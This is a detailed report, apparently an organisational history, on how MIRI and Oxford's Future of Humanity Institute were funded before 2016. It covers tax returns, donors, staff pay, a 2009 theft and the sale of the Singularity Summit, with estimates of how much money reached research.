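# How MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were funded before 2016, and what the money could support

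## The two organisations and the records of their money

Between about 2005 and 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford did much of the early work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Their staff studied what might happen if machines could outthink people, and how to make such machines safe, when few computer scientists saw the subject as part of their work. Both organisations were small, and both were late to take up deep learning, a way of building AI from large neural networks that overtook its rivals after 2012. Lack of money is one possible reason, so this report examines how much they had, who gave it and what it could have bought.

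### A charity in California

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. The wiki *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the date as 27 July. According to MIRI, the founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to think that such a system would not automatically have values people could live with, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem.

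The early documents support this. Foresight Institute's 2001 notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, includes Yudkowsky's statement that the long-term purpose was to design and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, which would become the first AI beyond human level. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the tax returns for 2000 to 2006 gave the purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for having benevolent goals. Open Philanthropy, a US funder now called Coefficient Giving that became a major supporter of both organisations from 2016, later quoted a milder founding mission, to help humanity prepare for machines that exceed human intelligence. The 2001 wording is better evidence of what the first donors thought they were funding.

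The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. MIRI (2013) announced its present name on 30 January 2013. Singularity University, a separate organisation, had acquired the institute's annual conference the month before, in a deal that included changing the institute's name so that the public would not confuse the two organisations. Below, "Singularity Institute" means the organisation before January 2013 and "MIRI" means it afterwards.

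MIRI is a nonprofit corporation with public charity status under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. Yudkowsky (2001) announced this status to a mailing list on 8 April 2001, in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* MIRI's board can hire whom it likes and spend an unconditional gift on anything within the charity's purpose, but MIRI has no parent institution to pay its staff if donations fall short. Open Philanthropy considered MIRI to be outside mainstream academia and expected it to get less money from traditional sources than most other research the funder might support.

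### A group inside an Oxford faculty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the final report of a researcher who worked there for most of its existence, is the fullest history. The institute's first money was a donation from the author James Martin, made through an Oxford body later renamed the Oxford Martin School. Bostrom gathered philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to work on what Sandberg describes as big-picture questions for civilisation, and tried to protect them from the ordinary pressures of academic life.

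Artificial intelligence was only one of the questions FHI studied. The ethics of human enhancement took up much of its time in the first few years, and AI safety became a major focus only around 2010. FHI's total income, even if fully recorded, would therefore overstate what it spent on AI.

FHI was never a separate legal entity. The university employed its staff, held its money and signed its contracts, and the Faculty of Philosophy handled the administration. Faculty members from outside the group sat on its appointment panels, and Sandberg writes that the need to satisfy them limited some of the hiring. He also records a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which was what it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. A grant awarded to FHI did not immediately pay for researchers, and a large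 part of one later grant stayed unspent because the faculty lacked the administrative capacity to hire. From 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

### Reading a Form 990

A US charity of any substantial size files a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, and anyone may read it. The IRS said in its instructions for the 2000 form that some people rely on the return as their main or only source of information about an organisation. That is nearly true for the Singularity Institute. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* links to its returns back to 2000. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organisation's charity database, has the main figures in digital form from 2010 on. For earlier years, readers must open the forms themselves.

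Smaller charities may file a shorter version, the 990-EZ. Reinhart (2011), in *SIAI—An Examination*, reviewed the returns for 2002 to 2009 as a prospective donor and found short forms for 2002 to 2004 and for 2008. The 2008 return therefore has less detail than those for 2007 and 2009. The charity probably filed the short form that year because the IRS had temporarily raised the limits while it introduced a redesigned form, not because the charity had shrunk.

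Five terms on the form matter most:

- Revenue is the year's income from every source.
- Contributions are the gifts and grants within it.
- Programme service revenue is money the charity earns by its own activities. At the time of Reinhart's review, all of the Singularity Institute's came from its conference.
- Expenses are the cost of the whole year's operations, research or not.
- Net assets are what the charity owns less what it owes at the end of the year.

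Net assets are the charity's reserves. Dividing them by yearly expenses gives its runway, the time it could last without new income. Revenue also includes investment income and gains or losses on asset sales. A loss on these sales can bring total revenue below contributions, which is why ProPublica shows contributions at more than 100 per cent of MIRI's revenue in some years.

A charity's revenue for a year can be very different from its research budget. For example, a hypothetical charity might receive $600,000 in gifts and $250,000 from conference tickets and sponsorship, and make $150,000 selling a web domain.

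| Revenue | | Expenses | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $600,000 | Research | $300,000 |
| Programme service revenue | $250,000 | Conference | $240,000 |
| Gain on sale of an asset | $150,000 | Outreach | $110,000 |
| | | Management and fundraising | $150,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | Total | $800,000 |

The charity has $1 million in revenue and a research budget of $300,000. The conference brings in a quarter of the revenue but only $10,000 after its own costs, and the income from selling the domain is a one-off. The unspent $200,000 goes into net assets. If those were $300,000 in January, they are $500,000 in December, enough to cover seven and a half months of expenses. If donors gave $100,000 on condition that the charity spend it on a workshop the following year, only $400,000 of the reserves is free, enough for six months.

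A charity that keeps its books on a cash basis counts a gift when the money arrives, while one that uses an accrual basis counts a firm pledge when the donor makes it, even if the money comes over three years. MIRI changed its method within the period, so a jump from one year to the next may partly reflect that change. Form 990 and audited accounts can also give different figures for the same year. The 2024 revenue in MIRI's *Financial Statements* is about a third higher than the figure on its Form 990, mainly because it includes the rise in value of investments that MIRI still held.

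Nobody can work out the number of researchers from the form's wage lines. The form separates the pay of officers and directors from other wages, and Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, was also an officer. His salary therefore appears under executive compensation, so a high figure on that line doesn't necessarily mean that the institute spent heavily on management. Reinhart found that until 2005 Yudkowsky's pay appeared as research grants, not salary. Contractors fall outside both wage lines. The division of costs between research and everything else is also an estimate. In its 2025 accounts, MIRI splits salaries according to management's view of how staff spent their time, and the much smaller charity of 2008 probably had no firmer basis.

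The returns are even less informative about donors. Under the IRS instructions, ordinary charities' schedules of contributors are not open to the public, although Reinhart found large donors from several years in the 2009 filing. Most other names come from the institute's own lists, which include only donors who gave $5,000 or more and were willing to be named.

The records also contain plain mistakes. In one return, Reinhart found an opening balance tens of thousands of dollars lower than he expected from the previous year, and suspected that the charity had left some programme costs out of part of the form. Yudkowsky told him that a payroll firm had paid a month of his 2010 salary in 2009, which made it look as if he had received a raise in 2009. MIRI lists reviews by outside accountants for 2012 to 2015 and full audits only from 2016. In a review, the accountant questions management and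 looks for figures that do not make sense; in an audit, the accountant also tests the records behind the figures. Figures for years before 2012 rest mainly on what the charity itself reported to the tax authority. They are good enough to show the scale of the organisation, but much less reliable for a difference of $20,000 between two years.

### Reading a university group's grants

FHI published no separate accounts. Oxford's yearly accounts cover the entire university and do not list a group of FHI's size on its own. The remaining sources are FHI's own reports, above all a long footnote in which Sandberg gives totals by funder. He warns that the history as a whole is neither unbiased nor complete.

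Sandberg's totals cover spans of years. One Martin School grant, with its extensions, runs from 2006 to 2012. Dividing it evenly gives only a guess at the yearly figure, since people join and leave and a new grant often goes unspent for months. The dates are also imprecise. FHI secured a second round of Martin School money in 2011, but Sandberg assigns it to 2012 to 2014.

Sandberg's breakdown of FHI's funding for 2005 to 2016 seems to omit project grants. He divides the funding among the Martin School, the insurance company Amlin and private donors, in shares that add up to 100 per cent. Yet he also describes an EU-funded project on human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008, and a 2015 award to FHI researchers from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that ran a grant programme for AI safety. The shares are therefore best read as covering FHI's main funders rather than all its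 income.

Overheads are the part of a research budget that pays for buildings, libraries, payroll and central administration. Since the mid-2000s UK universities have worked out the "full economic cost" of a project, which adds overheads to the direct costs of salaries, travel and equipment. The government's research councils normally pay 80 per cent of the full cost, many charities pay only the direct costs, and universities usually try to charge companies the full amount. Suppose a researcher costs £50,000 a year in salary and employer's contributions, and £90,000 at full economic cost. A grant of £450,000 then pays for nine years of that researcher's work if it covers only direct costs, and for five if it must cover the full cost. Sandberg's totals do not separate overheads from research, so any estimate of the staff they could support needs a range.

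Restricted funding is money that the recipient may spend only on the project or purpose the funder named. Much university research money is restricted. Sandberg recalls that on the EU project the group produced the "deliverables" it owed and tried to keep some protected time for the questions it cared about. He also reprints an online comment in which someone at FHI blamed the scatter of its early research on a lack of unrestricted money: without enough private donors, the group had to chase academic grants and do less relevant work to earn them. The comment was partly an appeal to donors, so it should be read with some caution, but it fits his own recollection that some research was there "just to pay the bills". Restricted money for other subjects did little for AI safety beyond keeping the institute open.

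### Years, currencies and people

All years below are calendar years. MIRI's accounting year also ends in December, but Oxford's financial year runs from August to July. Sums are not adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose by roughly a fifth between 2005 and 2015, so the early budgets bought somewhat more than the same sums would have later. Conversions from pounds to dollars use the average exchange rate for the year, or for the whole period of a multi-year grant. The choice of year matters because a pound was worth about $2.00 on average in 2007 and less than $1.60 in 2009. A steady grant in pounds therefore lost about a fifth of its dollar value between those years while paying the same Oxford salaries.

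Headcount is the number of people on the staff. Full-time equivalents count each person by the share of a full working week they work. A group with two full-time and two half-time researchers has a headcount of four but three full-time equivalents, and it supplies three person-years of work in a year. This report keeps the two measures separate because an old staff page usually gives only the headcount. Neither measure includes interns, visitors or unpaid associates. The loaded cost of a researcher is what the employer pays in a year for salary, taxes, benefits and a share of overheads, and it is the right figure to compare with a budget.

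### Deep learning and when it rose

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple non-linear function. To train a network, researchers repeatedly run examples through it, measure the error in its output and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The network learns to pick out useful features of the data, such as edges and shapes in a photograph, which engineers using older methods had to design by hand. Most of the basic ideas date from the 1980s or before, and interest revived around 2006. The turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest in image recognition by a wide margin with a deep network. By 2015 the method led in image and speech recognition and was spreading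 to translation and game-playing. MIRI announced a research agenda on machine learning in May 2016, alongside its older and more theoretical one. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers thought the older agenda especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years.

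## The Singularity Institute, 2005 to 2009, on a few large gifts

The Singularity Institute began 2005 with about $32,450 in the bank, less than the yearly cost of one employee. In 2009 it took in more than $600,000. Most of its money in between came from a few people, above all the investor and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel.

### The accounts

Reinhart found that the institute ran a surplus in every year except 2008, when it seems to have spent some of its 2007 surplus. Most of the yearly totals for 2005 to 2008 are only on the scanned returns, so the table gives exact amounts for some years and minimums for others.

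| Year | Income | Expenses | Result | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | – | – | Surplus of about $63,000 | $95,105 |
| 2006 | At least $100,000 | – | Surplus | – |
| 2007 | At least $323,000 | At least $101,577 | Surplus | – |
| 2008 | – | – | Deficit | – |
| 2009 | $626,825 | $508,000 to $627,000 | Surplus, less a theft of $118,803 | About $169,600 |

The 2009 income is the sum of $432,139 in gifts and $194,686 from the institute's conference, and excludes interest and other small items. The net assets for that year are ProPublica's figure for the end of 2010 minus the 2010 surplus, assuming nothing else changed the balance. The range for expenses is also inferred. The institute had a surplus before the theft, so it spent less than it received, but the theft appears to have wiped out the surplus, which therefore cannot have been much more than $118,803. On these figures,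 the reserves at the end of 2009 would have lasted three or four months.

Reinhart noticed that the institute reported a balance of $165,284 at the end of 2005 but only $95,105 at the start of 2006. He suspected that some costs were missing, and the gap of $70,179 supports this, since it is close to the $72,000 of programme costs listed elsewhere in the 2005 return. The surplus for 2005 was about $63,000 if the lower balance is correct, or about $133,000 if the higher one is. Reinhart also found an error of about five dollars in the 2004 return, which the institute corrected the following year. Neither error suggests missing money, since the later balances carry over correctly.

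Reinhart was open about his sympathy for the institute. He finished his study persuaded that he should donate, and MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, last updated in April 2026, records $50,050 in donations from him. Readers can easily check his arithmetic against the returns, but his judgement that the institute used its money efficiently deserves more caution.

### What a matching challenge adds

The institute's first large drive of the period, the Singularity Challenge, ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. Thiel promised to match other donors' gifts, up to $100,000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the drive succeeded in full, which means that it raised $200,000, half from Thiel and half from other donors.

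The institute received $200,000, but the challenge may have added much less than that. If, without the drive, other donors would have given $70,000 that winter and Thiel would still have given his $100,000, the challenge added $30,000. If Thiel would instead have given nothing, it added $130,000. And if some people gave in January what they had meant to give in June, part of the gain came out of the same year's later income. The accounts don't show which of these happened, and they split the drive between two years because it ran over New Year.

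Small donors face a version of the same problem. A match doubles the value of their gifts only if the large donor would otherwise have withheld the matching money. Khan (2010), in *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*, passed on an appeal from the last day of a later drive, when donors had given $88,160 toward another $100,000 limit. The remaining $11,840 counted double only if the matching donors would have kept that sum back had nobody claimed it.

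Matching drives also helped the institute meet a requirement of tax law. A US charity funded by gifts normally keeps its status as a public charity by showing that at least a third of its support over several years comes from the public. Each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 per cent of the total. For a charity with $1.5 million of support over the period, that limit is $30,000, so a single gift of $125,000 adds only $30,000 to public support, though all of it counts towards the total. A hundred gifts of $300 add $30,000 to both. Small donations therefore let a charity accept more from its large donors. By its drive of late 2010, the institute was running short of public support and said it needed small gifts for this reason.

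The same rule probably explains why the 2009 return names large donors from earlier years, since charities apply the test by listing every donor whose gifts went over the limit. Thiel's 2006 gift was an exception, and Reinhart learned of it from the institute.

### Thiel and the other large donors

Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers on 13 February 2006, six days before the first challenge closed. That May he took part in its first Singularity Summit, a public conference on the future of AI.

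The next drive was four times as large. In May 2007, Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* reported a $400,000 matching challenge backed by Thiel. *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, describes Thiel as the funder of the match, but the institute's announcement, which it quotes, thanks "our matching fund donors" in the plural. *Thiel Foundation*, a page on the longevity website Live Forever Club, puts his share at half, or $200,000. The page is a weak source, but its account fits the institute's wording better.

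The returns for 2007 show $125,000 from Thiel, well short of $200,000. He may have paid the rest later, or the other donors may not have given enough to claim the whole match. Robert Zahra gave $123,000 that year and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000, bringing the total from the three men to $323,000.

Reinhart writes that these gifts largely made up the institute's public support for 2007, so they were more than half of it. He also says contributions grew steadily over these years. If they rose every year, the 2007 total was below the 2009 total of $432,139, and three people gave about three-quarters or more of the 2007 money. Reinhart had expected to find many futurism enthusiasts giving small sums, and he admitted that he had been badly wrong.

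An institute that depends on a few large gifts can lose much of its budget when one donor changes his mind. It can hire after a good year, but there is little reason to expect that it will still be able to pay the salary three years later. A researcher with an academic career to protect would have seen that too.

MIRI now lists the Thiel Foundation among its past contributors, with a lifetime total of $1,627,000. The gifts of $100,000 and $125,000 are about 14 per cent of that, so most of Thiel's money came at other times. One later occasion was a dinner-hour event for other wealthy people in late 2010. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* reports that his foundation offered to match guests' gifts to eight organisations, including the institute, up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation. Xconomy's reporter guessed that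 200 people were there, so the match for the institute would have been at most $200,000, if every guest gave the full amount.

MIRI's list is a poor guide to how concentrated the early income was. It shows $146,700 from Cartmell, about half of it given in 2007, and omits Zahra, whose gift that year was almost as large as Thiel's.

The 2007 appeals give some idea of what these donors thought they were paying for. The appeal on Boing Boing was for a long-term research programme to develop "safe, stable self-improving systems", so a donor could reasonably have expected technical work on AI. In the announcement that Fight Aging! quotes, the institute said it had built the infrastructure to expand its research, education and outreach, and wanted money to pay for that expansion within the year. Under that description, the institute could spend most of the money on conferences and writing, and it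 did a lot of both.

### Pay and staff

Officers' pay jumped in 2006, when large gifts began to arrive regularly, then fell for several years while contributions grew. Yudkowsky's pay was the main expense. The 2009 return shows $95,550 for him, but that includes the month of 2010 salary that the payroll firm paid early. If the total covers thirteen months at a constant rate, his annual salary was about $88,200. His recorded pay rose 7.8 per cent from 2008 to 2009, which is consistent with the 8.3 per cent rise that one extra month on a flat salary would produce. His base salary had risen 20 per cent in 2008, which implies about $74,000 in 2007. Reinhart thought Yudkowsky could have earned a fair amount more as a software developer.

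In its list of achievements, the same return put $83,934 against Yudkowsky's completion of the Sequences, his long series of essays on rationality, and his plan to turn them into a book. Readers misunderstood this figure. The institute had entered the same salary twice, once as pay and once as the cost of a project, so adding the $83,934 to the $95,550 wrongly suggests that he earned almost $180,000.

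Michael Vassar, who became president in February 2009, received $52,083 that year. This was probably not a full year's pay, since it equals ten months at $62,500 a year. Together, the two men were paid less than a quarter of the institute's income for the year.

The number of paid staff is harder to establish. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives appointments and departures, from which one can count posts:

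| Year | People in named posts | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2006 | 2 or 3 | Yudkowsky; Tyler Emerson, executive director; perhaps Michael Anissimov, advocacy director |
| 2007–2008 | 3 or 4 | The same, with Ben Goertzel as director of research from September 2007 |
| 2009 | 5 by December | Yudkowsky, Vassar, Goertzel, Anissimov as media director, Amy Willey Labenz as compliance officer |

Someone who held a post did not necessarily draw a full-time salary. Anissimov had started as a volunteer, and he may have left for a time before the institute hired him as media director in early 2009. Goertzel had his own company, Novamente. The count also leaves out interns, contractors and research fellows without a dated appointment. Even with these uncertainties, the institute paid for perhaps one or two person-years of research a year before 2009. Yudkowsky and Vassar each reported a 60-hour week,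 so counting hours instead of people would raise the figure a little.

Outside money paid for more people on Goertzel's main project than the institute could fund itself. In July 2008 he launched OpenCog, an open-source attempt at a general AI, with support from the institute and Novamente. Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software, funded 11 interns on it that summer, more people than the institute had in named posts. OpenCog was a cognitive architecture, a design that combines separate components for reasoning, memory and learning, and it belonged to a different tradition from deep learning.

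### Summits and visiting fellows

The institute held the first Summit with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The second was a two-day meeting in the Bay Area in September 2007. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of the Wikipedia article from that time, places the third at the Montgomery Theater in San Jose in October 2008 and the fourth at the 92nd Street Y in New York in October 2009.

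Admission to the Singularity Summit was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge for tickets and take sponsors. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, spread over several lines of the institute's tax return. That was about four-fifths of Thiel's gift for the year. In the early years the conference competed with research for donors' money, but by 2009 it had a substantial income of its own.

The Visiting Fellows Program began in 2009, a year after the institute first took summer interns. Graduate and undergraduate students in fields related to AI came for several weeks, worked with the staff and wrote papers and talks. Many of them had found the institute through LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky set up in February 2009, and some later became researchers there. The returns do not list the programme's spending separately, so its cost per fellow is unknown. Reinhart asked the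 institute to itemise such spending. He also thought that 2009 had been cheaper and more productive than 2008, with a larger Summit and the new programme. Students on short visits were surely part of the reason, since they cost much less than research staff, though they also had less time to learn a new technical field.

### The theft of 2009

In November 2009 Willey Labenz, who had joined as an intern two months before, found that a contractor with access to the institute's accounts had been stealing from it. By the end of the year she was chief compliance officer. An early police notice listed the loss as $51,000, but the institute reported $118,803 in its tax return for the year.

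The stolen money equalled 19 per cent of the institute's income for 2009, or 27 per cent of its gifts. It was more than sixteen months of Yudkowsky's salary and nearly as much as Thiel had given in 2007. Without the theft, the institute would have ended the year with about $288,000, enough for five and a half to seven months of spending, instead of $170,000.

The institute pressed criminal charges instead of suing, partly to deter anyone else. It eventually recovered some of the money, but most was still missing in the spring of 2011. In the comments on *SIAI*, one commenter explained that board members could now watch the bank accounts online and reviewed the transactions at their monthly meetings. The board had also changed, and by then consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors, which gave donors a majority of the seats. Other commenters found it embarrassing that an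 organisation devoted to preventing catastrophes had not guarded against an ordinary fraud. That criticism was a little unfair, since many small charities let one person handle the money, but the fraud does show how little administration the institute had.

### What the institute published

For most of the period, Yudkowsky's writing was the institute's research. In January 2005 he published *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, an essay on what distinguishes a real explanation from a vague one. He also wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with the physicist Milan Ćirković. One chapter became a standard early statement of the case that advanced AI could be dangerous. In late 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson online about how quickly an AI might improve itself.

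The list grew in 2009. Reinhart reproduces the institute's own record, which has five papers along with a number of talks:

- *Changing the frame of AI futurism*, by Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon and three others, on forecasting with probability distributions instead of stories.
- *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*, by Carl Shulman.
- *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, by Shulman and Henrik Jonsson.
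- *Which Consequentialism? Machine Ethics and Moral Divergence*, by Shulman and Nick Tarleton.
- *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow.

The first four were presented at conferences on computing and philosophy. De Blanc's paper is the most mathematical. He considered an agent that is uncertain which of all computable environments it is in. He showed that, under certain assumptions, the expected value of any policy is undefined if there is no upper limit to how much the agent can value an outcome. Such an agent would have no basis for choosing one policy over another. The result concerns an idealised reasoner and can be checked without a computer.

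None of the five was an experiment in machine learning. This was partly for lack of money, since the institute could hardly have hired a team of engineers on these budgets. It was also partly a choice about how to use the researcher it had. Yudkowsky spent much of the time from 2006 to April 2009 writing the Sequences, which he hoped would attract capable people to the problem. In 2009 the institute charged about a year of his salary to the essays and the book.

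## The Singularity Institute, 2010 to 2012, with income from a conference

The Singularity Institute spent $644,669 in 2010 and $1,314,099 in 2012. It could double its budget because donors gave more and its yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, had become a significant source of income. But the Summit probably cost nearly as much as it brought in, and most of the extra spending went to things other than research.

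### The accounts

ProPublica lists the main figures for all three years. Percentages are shares of each year's revenue, and the totals include investment income of less than $500 a year.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $756,002 (83%) | $664,211 (70%) | $1,006,055 (62%) |
| Programme service revenue | $158,891 (17%) | $282,134 (30%) | $295,086 (18%) |
| Sales of assets | – | – | $332,324 (20%) |
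| Total revenue | $914,898 | $946,356 | $1,633,946 |
| Expenses | $644,669 | $955,744 | $1,314,099 |
| Result | $270,229 | –$9,388 | $319,847 |
| Net assets at year end | $439,831 | $430,443 | $752,290 |

In 2010 the institute saved almost 30 per cent of what it received, and it ended the year with enough reserves to cover eight months of spending at that year's rate. In 2011 spending rose by almost half and gifts fell by 12 per cent. Revenue stayed level only because the Summit grew. The institute ran a surplus in 2012, but without the sale of assets it would have lost $12,477.

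A few large donors still mattered a great deal. Staff said in early 2011 that Thiel had given $250,000 over the past year, about a third of 2010's gifts if it all arrived that year. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans matched other people's gifts up to $125,000 in a drive from 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011. Tallinn had become a donor after spending several days around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and finding no one. The next winter's drive started slowly. *SIAI*, Reinhart's study of the institute's finances, links to a December 2011 discussion of a $100,000 appeal that had raised only 20 per cent of its target.

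### What the Summit earned

The Summit took place in San Francisco in August 2010, New York in October 2011 and San Francisco again in October 2012. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* gives the usual attendance as over 800. If 800 people attended each year, the institute took in about $200 per person in 2010 and $350 to $370 in the next two years, including sponsorship and ticket sales.

| Summit | Revenue | Net result |
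|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $158,891 | Small surplus |
| 2011 | $282,134 | Unknown, probably near zero |
| 2012 | $295,086 | Unknown, probably near zero |

Reinhart found that the 2010 Summit made a surplus and that revenue had kept pace with costs, which had risen every year. In February 2011 the staff called the Summit "(slightly) revenue-positive" and put the institute's total expenses at around $500,000 a year. That estimate makes sense if they left the conference out because it paid for itself, since total spending in 2010, less the Summit's revenue, was $485,778. The Summit's costs for 2011 and 2012 are unknown, but even a profit or loss of 10 per cent would have been less than $30,000.

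A slight surplus could easily have been a slight loss once staff time was counted. Amy Willey Labenz, the chief operating officer, was also the Summit's executive producer from 2010 to 2012. Her salary was about $50,000 a year. If she spent four months of the year on the conference and the institute did not charge her time to it, the uncounted cost was about $17,000.

The Summit may have been worth more as a way of finding donors. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in late 2011, credited it with bringing in Tomer Kagan, later a donor and board member. Tallinn said in an exchange published by GiveWell (2011) that he valued the conference as a place to discuss and spread the institute's ideas. Donations from people who came through the Summit do not appear as programme service revenue, so the accounts understate what it brought in, and the returns do not show by how much.

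### The sale in December 2012

Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December that it had acquired the Summit, and said that the institute was becoming more focused on research. 33rd Square's *Singularity University Keeps On Acquiring* (2012) reported that the deal also included the rights to the name "Singularity Institute".

ProPublica lists $332,324 from sales of assets in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, without naming the assets. The 2012 sum is almost certainly from the Summit deal. This line of the return shows the gain on a sale, which is the price less the asset's book value, and the institute had reported nothing there in 2010 or 2011. It began 2012 with total assets of $439,304 and earned only $481 from investments that year, so it can hardly have made $332,324 by selling shares. A conference and a name that it had built up itself would have had little or no book value, so nearly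 the whole price would have counted as gain.

The source of the 2013 sum is less certain. It may have been a second instalment from Singularity University, or a profit from selling investments, which MIRI also had by then and which earned it $22,876 that year. In 2014 MIRI reported a loss of $129,329 on sales of assets, which cannot have been a payment for the Summit. The safer figure for the Summit's price is therefore $332,324. If the 2013 sum was also payment for the Summit, the full price was $698,130, almost as much as the conference had taken in over three years.

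The sale cost the institute very little. It lost nearly all its programme service revenue, which fell to $1,203 in 2013, but it no longer had to pay for the event. If the Summit had been making a surplus of $30,000 a year, the sale brought in eleven years of surpluses at once. It also freed staff from running the conference.

### Who worked there

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the US charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. His published notes (Karnofsky, 2011) give more detail on jobs and pay than the tax returns do. The table also includes Michael Anissimov, the media director, whom the interview does not cover.

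| Person | Work in early 2011 | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers** | | |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Two books on rationality | About $80,000 |
| Anna Salamon | Academic papers on the institute's ideas | $36,000 |
| Carl Shulman | The same | – |
| Peter de Blanc | Paper and demonstration for a conference on general AI | Room, board and $1,500 a month |
| Steve Rayhawk | Demonstration for the same conference | Room, board and $1,500 a month |
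| **Other staff** | | |
| Michael Vassar | President; planning an expert group on popular but poorly understood topics | $60,000 |
| Amy Willey Labenz | Chief operating officer | About $50,000 |
| Jasen Murray | Running the Visiting Fellows Program | Room, board and $1,500 a month |
| Michael Anissimov | Media director | – |

Several visiting fellows received only room and board. They worked on modeling a friendly AI, decision theory and ways of raising human intelligence. The main theoretical problem was how a program could keep the same goal while repeatedly rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky, the best-paid researcher, was writing for general readers. Vassar's expert group would have studied subjects such as diet and nutrition.

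The staff changed considerably over the next two years. Murray's fellows programme ended in March 2011, and the institute ran a "Rationality Boot Camp" that summer instead. Louie Helm became director of development, responsible for fundraising, in September. Vassar left in 2012 to co-found MetaMed, a medical research service for wealthy clients, with Tallinn. Thiel provided $500,000, half as much as the institute received from all its donors that year. In the spring of 2012 the rationality training became a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Anissimov left in January 2013, after the institute had stopped running the Summit.

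### How much reached research

In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had "largely focused on movement-building" for 12 years, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes. Research therefore took less than half the effort, and the pay figures suggest that it often took much less.

At most about $332,000 of the Singularity Institute's spending in 2010 could count as research. This includes Salamon's $36,000, the same amount for Shulman, $180,000 for the fellows programme at $15,000 a month, and Yudkowsky's $80,000 salary. A lower estimate of $162,000 leaves out Yudkowsky, since much of his time went to popular writing, and counts only half of the fellows programme.

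The same method gives $95,000 to $197,000 for 2011, because the fellows programme ran for only three months. The upper figure rises to about $240,000 if the institute kept de Blanc and Rayhawk for the rest of the year. In 2012 the institute spent $428,321 on wages of all kinds. If managers, fundraisers, and media and conference staff received about $200,000 of this, about $230,000 remained for researchers, or $150,000 excluding Yudkowsky.

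| Year | Expenses | Summit, if it broke even | Research, estimated | Research as share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $644,669 | $159,000 | $160,000–$330,000 | 25–50% |
| 2011 | $955,744 | $282,000 | $95,000–$240,000 | 10–25% |
| 2012 | $1,314,099 | $295,000 | $150,000–$230,000 | 10–20% |

Each estimate could be wrong by tens of thousands of dollars, and the 2012 range leaves out any researchers paid as contractors. But unless there were many such contractors, research spending did not double along with the budget. In 2013, when MIRI no longer ran the Summit or the rationality training, its expenses fell to $702,093, so close to half of the 2012 budget had probably gone to activities it had since given up.

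### New management

Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011, became a research fellow in September and took over as executive director in November, with no management experience. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's 2012 critique, he wrote that his method was to read what experts had written about a problem, consult people who had solved it before, and do what they said. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

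Under Muehlhauser the institute produced a strategic plan, a donor database and monthly progress reports, and in August 2012 it began a monthly newsletter. He was not sure this openness would bring in more money. He worried that many supporters gave out of general goodwill, and that they would find something new to disagree with in every detailed statement. Gifts rose by half in 2012, though it's impossible to say how much of the increase came from better communication.

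Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky disagreed in public about whether the improvements had needed money. Yudkowsky wrote that they could not have happened on the budgets of earlier years. Muehlhauser replied that many had cost very little, and that others had cost less than things the institute had already paid for, such as Ben Goertzel's AI research or apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows. Yudkowsky then clarified that donations had kept the institute going long enough to find Muehlhauser, and had let it risk paying him before anyone knew he would become director. He said he had known that he could not run the organisation himself, and that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either.

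Both accounts can be true. The institute needed money to survive, but it had also failed for years to make cheap improvements. One commenter had seen the same failure in several other charities, including the Wikimedia Foundation, and thought the institute was no worse than normal.

### Could it have used more money?

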